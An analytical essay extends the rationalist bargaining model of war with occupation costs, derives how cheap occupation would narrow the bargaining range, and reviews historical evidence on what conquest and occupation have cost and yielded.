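# Cheap occupation and the bargaining range in rationalist theories of war

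## Why war is a puzzle if both sides could settle

The bargaining model of war is a theory in political science that treats war as a failure to reach a settlement. Two sides want the same thing, usually territory. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it, and fighting destroys lives, equipment and output that an agreement would preserve. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations, and the political scientist James Fearon gave the idea its standard form in the 1990s. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that the model has since replaced an older account in widely used textbooks, in which states fight because victory is worth the losses.

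Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why wars keep happening even though they are costly. Leaders may be irrational, or they may collect the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon thought both explanations important but set them aside to study the harder case of leaders who weigh the costs, bear them, and still fight. He argued that the usual explanation, that such leaders expect to gain from war, is not enough. A war can benefit the winner and still be wasteful, because the two sides could have agreed beforehand on whatever division it produced and avoided the costs of fighting. The puzzle is why sides that can foresee a war's likely result don't agree to that result without fighting. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares this with an old puzzle about strikes, where a firm and a union lose weeks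 of output and wages before settling on terms they could have had on the first day.

### The model

Call the sides A and B, and let the prize be worth 1. An agreement gives A a share x and B the rest, 1 − x. If they fight instead, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, in the same units as the prize. Each side's war payoff, meaning what it expects from fighting after all costs, is then:

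- for A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A
- for B: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − c_B = 1 − p − c_B

A prefers an agreement to war if x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as x being less than p + c_B. Every division between those two points suits both sides better than fighting. This set of divisions is the bargaining range, and its width, W, is the distance between its ends:

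W = (p + c_B) − (p − c_A) = c_A + c_B

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, reaches the same conclusion by adding the two sides' war payoffs. The sum is 1 − (c_A + c_B), which is less than the 1 they could divide by agreement. The difference is the combined costs of war, a surplus the two sides can share if they avoid fighting.

In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100, and either can force a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. With the prize set at 1, A's share can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and W is 0.4. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

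| Case | p | c_A | c_B | Lowest share A accepts | Highest share B concedes | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon's example | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| A is stronger | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| War costs both sides half as much | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| War becomes cheap for A alone | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

When A grows stronger, the bargaining range shifts in A's favour but keeps its width, so B has to give up more. Lake and Wan say that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war. When A's costs of war fall, however, the lowest share A will accept rises while the most B will concede stays the same, so the range narrows.

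The sum c_A + c_B gives the width of the range only while both ends lie between 0 and 1, since nobody can own less than nothing or more than everything. Suppose A is certain to win, so p = 1, and each side's cost is still 0.2. A will accept any share above 0.8. B would give up the entire prize rather than fight, so B's costs no longer widen the range, and W equals A's cost alone, 0.2 instead of 0.4. B may still keep up to a fifth of a prize it would certainly lose in a war, because taking it would cost A that much. Slantchev concludes more generally that even a sure loser keeps some bargaining power as long as it can impose costs on the winner.

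Where the border runs today does not matter much either. Suppose A holds only 0.2 of the prize in the first case of the table. A would rather fight than accept that share, but B would rather concede anything up to 0.7 than fight, so B gives way and the border moves without a war. The two sides cannot both prefer war to their present shares. Their war payoffs add up to 0.6 and their present shares to 1, so at least one of them already has more than it would get from war.

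### What the result depends on

The terms c_A and c_B measure each side's cost of war relative to the value it places on the prize. A war that costs a side $10 billion has c = 0.2 if the prize is worth $50 billion to it, and c = 0.02 if the prize is worth $500 billion. Two states that care little about an issue therefore have a wide bargaining range over it, even if a war between them would do little damage. The costs are net of anything a side gains from the fighting itself. Fearon assumes both costs are positive, which rules out people who enjoy war for its own sake.

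Fearon also treats each side as a single actor with one set of interests, but real leaders often bear only part of the cost of war. The Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* gives the example of Vladimir Putin, an autocrat who need not weigh the interests of soldiers and citizens and who will accept costs for the sake of glory. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli 2009) counts such leaders as a separate cause of war, one that can operate even where agreements are fully enforceable. Suppose A's leader personally bears a cost of only 0.05 in Fearon's example and expects glory worth 0.1. Then c_A is −0.05, and the lowest share the leader will accept is 0.55, while B will still concede up to 0.7. The leader's bias narrows the bargaining range, but a deal becomes impossible only when the leader's net gain from fighting exceeds the cost to the other side.

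The formulas above also assume that the sides are risk-neutral, meaning they value an even chance of the whole prize as much as half of it for certain. If they dislike gambles, the range gets wider. For a side that values a share x at √x, an even chance of everything or nothing is worth 0.5, the same as a certain quarter of the prize, since √0.25 = 0.5. Two such sides would both prefer any split between 0.25 and 0.75 to a war without costs that each had an even chance of winning. If a leader loved gambling, there might be no split that both sides preferred to war. Fearon allows that Hitler may have been such a leader, but doubts there have been many.

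The argument depends more on the last two assumptions. There must be a true p that is the same for both sides, even if they do not know it, and the prize must be divisible finely enough for some share to fall inside the range. Fearon thought that under these conditions reasonable leaders should always find a settlement better than war. Lake and Wan note that most pairs of states live in peace, including some with serious quarrels. The puzzle is why some pairs fail to settle even though a bargaining range exists.

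### Why bargaining still fails

One reason is private information, meaning knowledge of one's own strength or costs that the other side lacks. If both players in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each thinks war is worth $80, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. The two sides could correct this by sharing what they know, but each has reason to bluff. A side that looks stronger or more willing to fight gets a better deal, so the other side has little reason to believe its claims. A side with a good war plan may also spoil the plan by revealing it. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese government would have compromised, but it could not convince the Russians to do the same without revealing how it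 planned to win. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends the argument to AI agents that negotiate with one another, and warns that general advances in AI may not remove such failures, because they come from incentives rather than a lack of ability.

The other reason is a commitment problem: a deal better than war exists, but one side would later have reason to break it. Johnson (2026), in *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?*, points out that a car buyer can take a cheating dealer to court, while states have no court with comparable power over them. The lack of a court usually does no harm, because the threat of war is enough to keep both sides to a division inside the range, but it does when the range is about to move. In 1914, on Fearon's reading, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might gladly have promised to leave Austria-Hungary alone in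 the Balkans in return for peace, but once Russia was stronger, nothing would have held it to the promise. The terms a stronger Russia could demand were enough to alarm Germany, even if it did not expect an invasion. This problem can arise without any bluffing, and the two sides may agree completely about their chances both now and later. Fearon doubts that Germany's fear produced the war by itself, but he thinks it made Berlin more willing to run the risk.

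Political scientists disagree about how much weight each reason deserves. Powell observes that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, by which time the fighters know each other's strength very well, so he leans towards commitment problems as the cause of long wars. He calls this a research bet and grants that uncertainty may well explain how fighting starts.

### Prizes that cannot be divided

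Some prizes seem impossible to divide. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and half a line of fortifications may be useless to whoever holds it. If A and B will each accept no less than 0.3 of the prize, but the only possible shares are 0 and 1, they cannot reach any deal in the bargaining range. Fearon accepted this as a third logically sound explanation of war but thought it a weak one in practice. States can pay each other, as the United States paid France for Louisiana and Russia for Alaska. They can also trade one issue against another, take turns, or draw lots. Sicilian mafia bosses have reportedly shared out building contracts by lottery to avoid a war among themselves. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over the Spanish throne, and custom and domestic politics, rather than the nature of a throne, kept the candidates from reigning in alternate years.

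Robert Powell went further in 2006 and argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. In Jackson and Morelli's summary, his argument rests on a lottery. If the two sides in Fearon's example draw lots for the throne at the same odds that war would give them, each expects 0.5, against 0.3 from fighting. So both prefer this agreement to war, even though the prize stays whole. But after the draw the loser has nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.3 to it, so it would do better to reject the result and fight. This is a commitment problem, because a deal better than war is available but both sides can foresee that one of them would break it.

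Slantchev considers practical cases and mostly agrees. One state can own an oil field and pay the other a share of the income, and the payments will continue because the other could still go to war if they stopped. This fails for a mountain pass or a fortress, because holding it also makes a state harder to fight, but then the cause of war is the shift in power and a promise nobody can rely on. Holy places seem the most likely remaining examples of indivisible issues. Lake and Wan keep such issues on their list partly because of religious and nationalist attachments to land. Yet rival faiths have shared sacred sites by dividing the ground or the days of the week, and a leader who declares a site indivisible may only be bargaining for more.

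Powell's argument leaves a small gap, because believers might find drawing lots for a shrine as offensive as losing it. A lottery is then better than war only if the offense does less harm than fighting would. In his later chapter, Powell writes that indivisibilities are "probably best seen" as a kind of commitment problem, and that seems about right.

### The cost of keeping what one has won

So far, c_A and c_B have each been a single number. Slantchev lists what goes into them: the destruction of life and property, the supply of armies, and the damage to an economy when men and money leave civilian work. He then assumes that the victor gets the full value of the loser's entire territory. But actual conquerors have had to garrison, police and administer territory whose people could flee, strike or blow up the railway. A government that expects those occupation costs has one more reason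 to settle, which widens the bargaining range. If machines could do most of the work of occupation, how much would that range shrink, and would the two sides still find a deal within it?

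## How occupation costs enter the bargaining range

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) objected that bargaining theory ignores what a victor must spend on governing after a war. Lake based the criticism on the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, and later wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the Bush administration had judged the war's prospects by whether it would remove Saddam Hussein, without considering the cost of running the country afterwards. Debs and Monteiro dispute Lake's wider reading of that war, but the point about governing costs does not depend on that reading. Lake and Wan's more recent account of the work left for the theory covers leaders' psychology and private incentives, but still does not mention the cost of governing.

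A defender of the model could account for occupation by adding the cost of the garrison to c_A. But a side bears that cost only if it wins, whereas it bears the cost of fighting either way. The cost of war then depends on the chance of victory, which changes some results of the simple model.

### Who pays, and when

Fighting costs, written f, are the one-off losses of life, equipment and output in the war itself, measured as a share of the prize's total value. Both sides bear them, whoever wins.

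Occupation costs, written k, are the share of a conquered prize's value that the winner uses up in holding it. They include the cost of the garrison and output lost to resistance. Only the winner bears them, in every period it stays.

The loser's harm, written h, is what a defeated side suffers beyond losing the prize, such as reprisals or expulsion.

An occupation that looks cheap beside the war can cost far more, because f is a single loss and k recurs. A conquered province yields income every year, so its total value depends on how much the conqueror cares about later years. The discount factor δ is the weight a side gives to next year relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, an income of 0.1 a year for ever is worth 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1 today. A war that costs the conqueror half a year's income from the province therefore has f = 0.05. An occupation that uses up half the income every year takes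 half the province's total value, so k = 0.5, ten times as much.

If resistance dies down, k is an average of the yearly occupation costs, with later years discounted by δ. Suppose that holding the province costs 0.8 of its income for the first five years and 0.2 after that. At δ = 0.9, the first five years carry 41 percent of the weight, and k is about 0.45. A more patient conqueror, with δ = 0.98, gives those years less than 10 percent of the weight, so k is about 0.26, and a fierce but short resistance does little to deter it.

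### Conquest and coercion

Not every use of force leads to an occupation. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, distinguishes conquest from coercion. Conquest is taking property or territory or subjugating people, while coercion is getting others to give way without controlling them directly. A mugger who demands money is coercing his victim, even if he injures him, because the victim still decides whether to hand over the money. Knocking the victim unconscious and going through his pockets would be conquest.

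Occupation costs matter directly only for conquest. A state that bombs its neighbour until the neighbour changes a policy never has to police the neighbour's towns, but it has to wait for the neighbour to give in. Gartzke notes that bombing in the Gulf War of 1991 wrecked many of Saddam Hussein's palaces but did not make him withdraw from Kuwait, and the decision remained his while the coalition relied on coercion. Coercion also has costs. *The Power to Hurt* (2003) points out that a state usually has to bear some costs to impose them, and gives the example of the Vietnam War, when the American government ruled out bombing irrigation works. Such attacks might have hurt North Vietnam badly, but President Johnson feared that they would bring China into the war.

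Conquest suits disputes over things that one side can physically take. Gartzke argues that in a dispute over policy, force has to get the other side to consent, so a cheaper garrison does not help much. The formulas below therefore apply to prizes such as land, minerals and factories.

A threatened country can also try to raise k. Gartzke's example is Estonia, which cannot keep out a much larger neighbour but has used insurgency to make occupation expensive. This kind of defence makes victory worth less to the winner but hardly changes p.

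### The extended formula

The table shows what each side has after a war that A wins with probability p.

| Outcome | Probability | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | p | 1 − k_A − f_A | −h_B − f_B |
| B wins | 1 − p | −h_A − f_A | 1 − k_B − f_B |

Multiplying each result by its probability and adding gives the war payoffs:

- for A: p(1 − k_A) − f_A − (1 − p)h_A
- for B: (1 − p)(1 − k_B) − f_B − p·h_B

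A's war payoff is again the lowest share it will accept, and B will concede up to 1 minus its own war payoff, or p + (1 − p)k_B + f_B + p·h_B. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

W = f_A + f_B + p·k_A + (1 − p)k_B + p·h_B + (1 − p)h_A

Each cost is weighted by the probability that it will be incurred. Fighting costs count in full because every war involves them. A's occupation costs (k) and the harm to B (h) are multiplied by p, the probability that A wins, because they arise only if A wins. If k and h are zero, the formula reduces to the simple one, W = c_A + c_B.

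This is a derivation from the standard model, not a published result, though part of it has a close precedent. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) assumes that fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value, so A's war payoff is p(1 − d). Powell's d represents wartime destruction rather than the cost of a garrison, but it reduces the value of winning in the same way as k.

In the simple model, a change in p moved the range without changing its width. With occupation costs, it can also change the width. Suppose k_A = 0.5, each side has fighting costs of 0.05, and there are no other costs. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lowest share A will accept rises from 0.20 to 0.35, while the highest share B will concede rises from 0.55 to 0.85. W therefore grows from 0.35 to 0.50. A's expected value from war rises only half as much as B's falls, so the range widens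 as a side with high occupation costs grows stronger. If both sides have the same k, both ends of the range move by the same amount, and W equals f_A + f_B + k at any p, as long as both ends lie between 0 and 1.

### A worked example

Let A be the stronger side, with p = 0.8. Fighting costs each side 0.05, holding the prize would cost B nothing if it won (k_B = 0), and neither side fears any harm from defeat beyond losing the prize. Only A's occupation costs change from row to row.

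| k_A | Lowest share A accepts | Highest share B concedes | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

In the first row, holding the prize would use up everything it yields. A's war payoff is 0.8 × 0 − 0.05 = −0.05, and since no share can be below zero, the range starts at 0. A would be worse off fighting even if it owned none of the prize, so its threat to fight is not credible. B would give up to 0.85 of the prize to avoid a war, but it has no reason to give up anything.

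As k_A falls, the lower end of the range rises and the upper end stays fixed. B's war payoff does not depend on k_A, because a defeated B loses the prize whatever A's garrison costs. The deals that drop out are the ones that were best for B, so the first effect of cheap occupation is worse terms for the weaker side. If the two sides always settled at the midpoint of the range, B's share would be 0.40 at k_A = 0.5, 0.24 at k_A = 0.1 and 0.20 at k_A = 0.

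B can do somewhat better if it makes the only offer. In Powell's version of the game, B proposes a division, which A can accept or reject, and both know all the payoffs. B offers exactly what A would expect from fighting and keeps everything the two save by avoiding war. In the example, it would offer 0.35, then 0.67, then 0.75. A would accept each time, so there would be no war, but B's share would fall from 0.65 to 0.25.

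Even if occupation costs nothing, a bargaining range of 0.10 remains, equal to the sum of the fighting costs. As long as a war would destroy something the attacker values, there is a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Cheap occupation therefore cannot by itself cause a war between two sides that know each other's strength and can rely on each other's promises. But reducing the occupation cost k_A from 0.5 to 0 shrinks the range by four fifths.

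If B acquires the cheaper methods as well, the upper end of the range also moves. When k falls from 0.5 to 0 for both sides, the range narrows from between 0.35 and 0.95 to between 0.75 and 0.85. B will concede less than before because its small chance of winning is now worth more to it. Most of the narrowing is still at the lower end, because A is much more likely to be the occupier.

Suppose A's leaders in the example leave out governing costs in the way Lake describes, taking k_A to be 0 when it is really 0.5. They will refuse any share below 0.75, although a share of 0.35 would be as good for them as war. Deals between 0.75 and 0.85 are still possible, so the mistake does not make war inevitable. But if B has estimated the cost of an occupation correctly, it may think A is bluffing and offer 0.5, and A would then start a war worth only 0.35 to it.

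### When an empty threat becomes credible

Whether A makes demands at all depends on what it already has. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to the status quo. If A now holds a share q of the prize, it is dissatisfied when p(1 − k_A) − f_A is greater than q. Rearranged, the condition is:

k_A < 1 − (q + f_A) ÷ p

In the example, when A holds q = 0.3, the threshold for occupation costs is 1 − 0.35 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.56. Above that, A would be worse off going to war over the border, so B can ignore its threats. Below it, the threats are credible and B has to give something up. With q = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.31. If A already holds 0.75 or more, it gains nothing by fighting, even when occupation is free.

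A small fall in occupation costs may therefore reopen a settled border even when a larger earlier fall had no effect. If A holds 0.3, a fall in k_A from 1 to 0.6 changes nothing, but a further fall to 0.5 makes A dissatisfied. The effects should be strongest where a powerful state holds much less than it could win because the people across the border would be too hard to rule. There, lower occupation costs create a new dispute, and negotiations over it can fail.

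### Land that is costly to hold after a deal

The formula assumes that A can enjoy its share of a peaceful settlement at no cost, but if B signs a province away, the people there may resist the new government just as they would have resisted an army. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, criticises bargaining theory for treating peace as costless. Peace can include arms races, sanctions and the extraction of tribute, and Coe argues that in some cases these left both sides worse off than a war would have. Coe attributes the American War of Independence to the cost of extracting wealth from the colonies.

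Suppose that land given up by treaty is just as costly to hold as conquered land. At k_A = 0.5, a share x is then worth only x/2 to A. War is still worth 0.35, so A will accept no share below 0.70. The range runs from 0.70 to 0.85, a width of 0.15 instead of 0.50. If occupation becomes free, the width falls to 0.10, so it shrinks by one third rather than four fifths.

High occupation costs widen the bargaining range only to the extent that a deal lets A avoid them. A deal does this best when it leaves B's government in charge of its own people and transfers something else, such as a share of a mine's income. Gartzke describes a rougher version, in which powerful states let local dictators govern and took what they wanted through them. If occupation becomes cheap, A loses one of its main reasons to prefer such arrangements to direct rule.

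### Wars for part of the prize

Fearon assumes that the winner of a war chooses its favourite outcome. When occupation is free, that is always the whole prize, but a winner that has to pay for a garrison may want less. Gartzke says that Israel could have conquered the neighbours it fought, but would then have had to administer large Arab populations. Israel won its wars and kept its aims limited. According to *The Power to Hurt*, research on war underappreciates how war aims depend on circumstances.

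This can change the effect of cheap occupation on the range. Suppose half the prize is thinly populated land that A could hold for a tenth of its value, and the other half is a hostile city that would cost more to hold than it yields. If A wins, it takes the land, worth 0.45 after occupation costs, and leaves B the city. With p and f as before, A's war payoff is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.31. B keeps half the prize if it loses and all of it if it wins, so its war payoff is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.55, and it will concede up to 0.45. The range runs from 0.31 to 0.45.

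If the city becomes as cheap to hold as the land, A would take everything, and the range runs from 0.67 to 0.85, as in the third row of the table. Its width, W, rises slightly, from 0.14 to 0.18, because A would now bear the cost of an occupation it would previously have avoided. But B is far worse off, because the best deal it could hope for now leaves it 0.33 of the prize, down from 0.69. A reader who looks only at W can miss the main consequence of cheap occupation, which in this case is that A would fight for more.

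### A conqueror with no use for the people

So far the people of the conquered territory have been a burden to A because they resist. But they also work and pay taxes, which may be why the territory is worth having. A conqueror that wants only the land or what lies under it would not need them. Gartzke points out that a state can acquire space without its population by evicting or murdering the inhabitants. Occupation costs are then close to zero, while the harm to the loser is very large.

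If k_A = 0 and h_B = 0.2 in the original example, B's war payoff is 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.01. B would rather hand over the whole prize than fight, so the bargaining range runs from 0.75 to 1. Its width is 0.25, compared with 0.10 without the harm. A value of 0.2 is low for the loss of people's homes or lives, but a higher value would not widen the range further, because B cannot give up more than the whole prize.

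The deals in this wider range are harsher for B. At the midpoint, B keeps 0.125 of the prize, compared with 0.20 if defeat meant only losing territory. The threat of atrocity gives the two sides more possible deals that avoid war by making B willing to accept almost any terms. A wide bargaining range therefore does not imply that the peace will be good for the weaker side.

Conquerors have driven people out for reasons other than wanting their land. Gartzke attributes some ethnic cleansing and forced migration to the wish to weaken an enemy that might recover and fight again. If a country's military strength came from automated factories rather than its population, a victor would gain less by removing people and more by seizing or destroying the factories. This motive for harming the defeated would then weaken, even if the conqueror also had less need of them as workers.

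The calculation also assumes that B's people are safe once B has given way. If they would instead suffer the same harm after a peaceful handover, a deal that gives A the share x is worth 1 − x − 0.2 to B, and B prefers it to war only if x is below 0.81. The range shrinks to between 0.75 and 0.81, which is narrower than it would be with no threat of harm. If h_B were above 0.5, no deal would be acceptable to both sides, because fighting would be the only chance B's people had of escaping the harm.

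## What conquest and occupation have cost and yielded

Machines that make occupation cheaper can narrow the bargaining range a great deal only where occupation was expensive to begin with, so their potential effect depends on what occupation has cost in the past. Costs and returns have varied enormously. Some conquerors lived off the people they conquered for years, while others spent more than the territory could have yielded.

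### What Germany took from Western Europe

Germany's occupation of France in the Second World War is a well-documented case of a profitable occupation. After the armistice of June 1940, Germany charged France 400 million francs a day, supposedly to cover the cost of the German troops there. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White 2006) puts the payments at about 37 percent of French output in both 1941 and 1942, and at more than 55 percent in 1943. These shares are somewhat too high because the official output figures miss the black market, but the payments also exclude whatever German forces seized without compensation. After allowing for inflation, France paid 111 percent of its 1939 output over the whole occupation. By comparison, the part of Germany's reparations after the First World War that experts took seriously came to 83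 percent of a year's output, and Germany defaulted.

The German garrison in France cost far less than the occupation charge the French paid. German buyers spent the surplus on French goods, at an exchange rate that overvalued their currency by half or more. Scherner and White write in *Paying for Hitler's War* that a considerable share of the French payments went to the war on the Eastern Front. So k in France was well below 1, although these figures are not enough to calculate its exact value.

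Germany kept its costs down by leaving most of the administration to the French state. The collaborating government at Vichy ran economic policy in both the occupied and the unoccupied zone and decided how to raise the money for the payments. About 30 percent came from taxes, 36 percent from borrowing and 34 percent from creating money. The Wilson Quarterly (2008), summarising a later version of the study by Occhino and colleagues, reports their conclusion that the payments were probably the most a conqueror can extract while leaving a state intact.

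The Netherlands, like France, delivered between a third and a half of its industrial output to Germany, but Denmark delivered only about a tenth. Scherner and White attribute the difference to politics. People also hid some of what they produced, and clandestine production in the Netherlands amounted to 20 to 25 percent of farm output. Even so, money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs.

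### Whether ruthlessness pays

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) argued that a ruthless conqueror can profit from a modern industrial country by suppressing opposition and compelling the defeated society to cooperate. Many scholars had assumed that a nationalist population would strike, sabotage and rebel until the occupation cost more than it brought in. Liberman compared the German occupations in both world wars with the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Where conquest failed to pay, as in Belgium in the First World War and during the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, he blamed a lack of ruthlessness.

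In Liberman's view, modernisation helps the conqueror. A rich country has more to take, and its city workers cannot grow their own food, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving. Cameras, microphones and computerised records may help people organise, but he thought they would help the police more.

The book's balance sheets leave out the cost of the fighting, foreign sanctions and any strategic value of the land. Liberman accepts that conquest usually does not pay once the cost of seizing territory and the reactions of rival states are counted. His claim is therefore about k and is compatible with a large f. The two-sided formula omits the reactions of rivals, which can be ruinous. A sceptical review of the book, Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*, points out that Japanese expansion led to war with the much stronger United States, and that Soviet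 domination of Eastern Europe led to NATO and an expensive arms race.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, made two objections to the evidence. The first is that the book covers only countries that an invader had beaten and then tried to exploit. A population that does not fight hard against an invasion may not resist the occupation much either. Germany defeated and held France fairly easily, but it might have had much more trouble holding Britain.

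If conquerors tend to avoid people who would be hard to rule, the occupations on record were cheaper than the ones that never happened would have been. Where high occupation costs have kept the peace, there is no occupation to measure. The low k in France is therefore a poor guide to how much deterrence cheaper occupation would remove elsewhere.

The other objection concerns the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, the only case after 1945. A RAND study put the cost of the Soviet empire as a whole at up to 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980, and 64 percent of that went to Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report estimated the yearly subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion, a figure that shocked the Soviet premier. Liberman counts the allies' spending on their own armies as an offset, since those armies supposedly served Soviet security. Brooks doubts that Moscow could have relied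 on Polish, Czechoslovak or Hungarian troops in a war with NATO.

They also disagree about the Soviet troops in the region. The Soviet Union needed a large military intervention only three times. This may mean that control was cheap, or that the troops already there prevented unrest and should be counted as a cost of occupation. It is hard to tell how much of that force was there to face NATO and how much to control the local population. Brooks is more convincing on the Soviet case, since the expense was a main reason Moscow gave up the empire, but the failure of one empire does not invalidate the evidence from Western Europe.

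### Wealth that is hard to seize

Brooks also argued that conquest had become less profitable even where nobody resists, because of how the richest countries now produce things. A conqueror can hold land and ship machinery home, but much of the wealth in these countries lies in what people know. The most skilled people are also the most able to leave. Those who stay are hard to monitor, because an overseer can tell whether a miner is working but not whether an engineer is trying to solve a problem. Close supervision also tends to reduce innovation. Investors will not put money into risky new products under an occupier, who cannot credibly promise not to confiscate the profits.

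Firms have also spread production across borders. An invader might once have captured a whole car industry, but may now get a factory that makes only transmissions. The invader would have to buy or build the other parts, and the factory's old customers would look for a safer supplier. Research has spread too, through alliances between firms in different countries. By one count, new agreements of this kind in information technology and biotechnology rose from an average of 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s.

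All these losses act like occupation costs in the formula because they reduce the prize's value to a conqueror but not to its present owner. A garrison of machines could stop a strike, but it would not bring back engineers who had emigrated or customers who had changed suppliers.

When a state's companies can get what they want through foreign investment, the state already has much of what conquest would give it. Brooks gives the example of Canada, which the United States could easily conquer but has no reason to. By 1989 American firms owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations. In the previous section's terms, investment raises q, the share a state holds without fighting, which makes the state less likely to be dissatisfied.

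These arguments are deductive, and Brooks says there have been too few recent conquests of advanced countries to test them. They also apply only to the most advanced economies. An oil field, by contrast, cannot be moved out of a conquered country and is worth much the same to whoever controls it.

### The oil and gas of the Persian Gulf

If oil is so easy to take, it is strange that powerful countries have not taken more of it. Coe and Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, ask why such countries no longer conquer states with easily extractable wealth. Their answer is that economic growth has made conquest too expensive for them. A more productive country needs fewer people and machines to conquer a given target, because its military prowess is greater: each unit of labour and capital produces more military power. But each of those units would also have produced more in the civilian economy,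 so its opportunity cost is higher. The cost of a conquest can be written as:

cost = (military power needed ÷ military prowess) × opportunity cost per unit

Suppose a country's military prowess doubles while its civilian output per unit of resources triples. It can take the same target with half the resources, but each unit it diverts would have produced three times as much, so the conquest costs 50 percent more. Coe and Markowitz document that investment in innovation has gone mainly to civilian uses since at least 1950, so rising productivity should have made conquest less profitable. The effect would reverse if military innovation, in AI for instance, outpaced civilian innovation.

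They test this by estimating what conquering the Persian Gulf's oil and gas reserves would have been worth to the United States in 2003 and to Iraq in 1990. Neither country conquered the whole region, so they take the costs from wars that did happen. For the United States, they use the cost of the Iraq War as a lower bound, because seizing the Gulf's reserves would have meant holding more than Iraq, among people who knew that the Americans meant to keep the oil. For Iraq, they use the cost of its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988 as an upper bound, because Iran was a much larger and stronger opponent than the Gulf monarchies.

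| Billions of 2007 dollars a year | United States, 2003 | Iraq, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 82 | 159 |
| Cost | at least 198 | at most 123 |
| Profit or loss | a loss of at least 116 | a profit of at least 36 |
| Cost ÷ benefit | at least 2.4 | at most 0.77 |

Both results are cautious, because the United States loses money even at the lowest plausible cost and Iraq makes money even at the highest. The United States would still have lost $39 billion a year if the reserves had been worth as much to it as to Iraq, so the difference in benefits does not explain the contrast.

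The United States used about a fifth of the labour that Iraq did, at about seven times the cost per head. These figures imply that the total American cost was about 1.4 times the Iraqi one, which is close to the actual ratio of 1.6. Higher productivity saved labour, but not enough to offset the higher cost of each soldier.

Both conquests are hypothetical, so the estimates depend on how well the Iraq War and the Iran–Iraq War approximate them. The estimates also leave out the penalties for breaking the norm against conquest, such as those Iraq incurred in 1991, when a coalition drove its army out of Kuwait.

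More importantly here, the cost figures combine fighting and occupation. If occupation made up three quarters of the American figure of $198 billion, free occupation would leave a cost of about $50 billion, and the conquest would earn $32 billion a year. If occupation made up half, the remaining $99 billion would still exceed the benefit. The conquest would break even if occupation made up 59 percent. Most of the American cost probably came from occupation, since Baghdad fell within a month and American troops stayed until 2011. The Iran–Iraq War, however, was nearly all fighting. The comparison between the two countries is therefore partly between an occupation and a conventional war, and it cannot show how k alone varies with productivity.

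### How many soldiers it takes

Military planners measure occupation costs more directly, by the number of soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) argued that the force needed to keep order depends on the size of the population and has little to do with the number of guerrillas. The troops have to protect and control everyone, including the many who never join an insurgency.

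| Place | Security forces per 1,000 inhabitants | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3 | ordinary policing |
| American zone of Germany, after October 1945 | 2.2 | public order and the black market |
| Cambodia, UN mission | 2.2 | no presence outside the large towns |
| Punjab, India | 5.7 | harsh campaign against Sikh militants |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | separating the sides in a civil conflict |
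| Malaya, 1952 | 20 | insurgency |
| Northern Ireland | 20 | kept up for more than 25 years |

The figure of 20 per thousand later became something of a rule. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) recounts that applying it to Iraq in 2003 gave a force of 500,000 for 25 million people. Quinlivan had called these cases suggestive rather than definitive, and some of the forces in them did not succeed. The range may be more useful than the rule. It runs from about as many soldiers per resident as an American city has police, for a quiet population, to nine times as many for a rebellious one.

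An occupier also needs more troops than it deploys at any one time, because other units have to rest and retrain before they relieve those on the ground. Quinlivan estimated that holding a city of one million with more than ten troops per thousand residents could require a quarter of the regular infantry battalions in the US Army of 1995. Within two years, every infantry soldier would have served there, and many would have begun a second tour.

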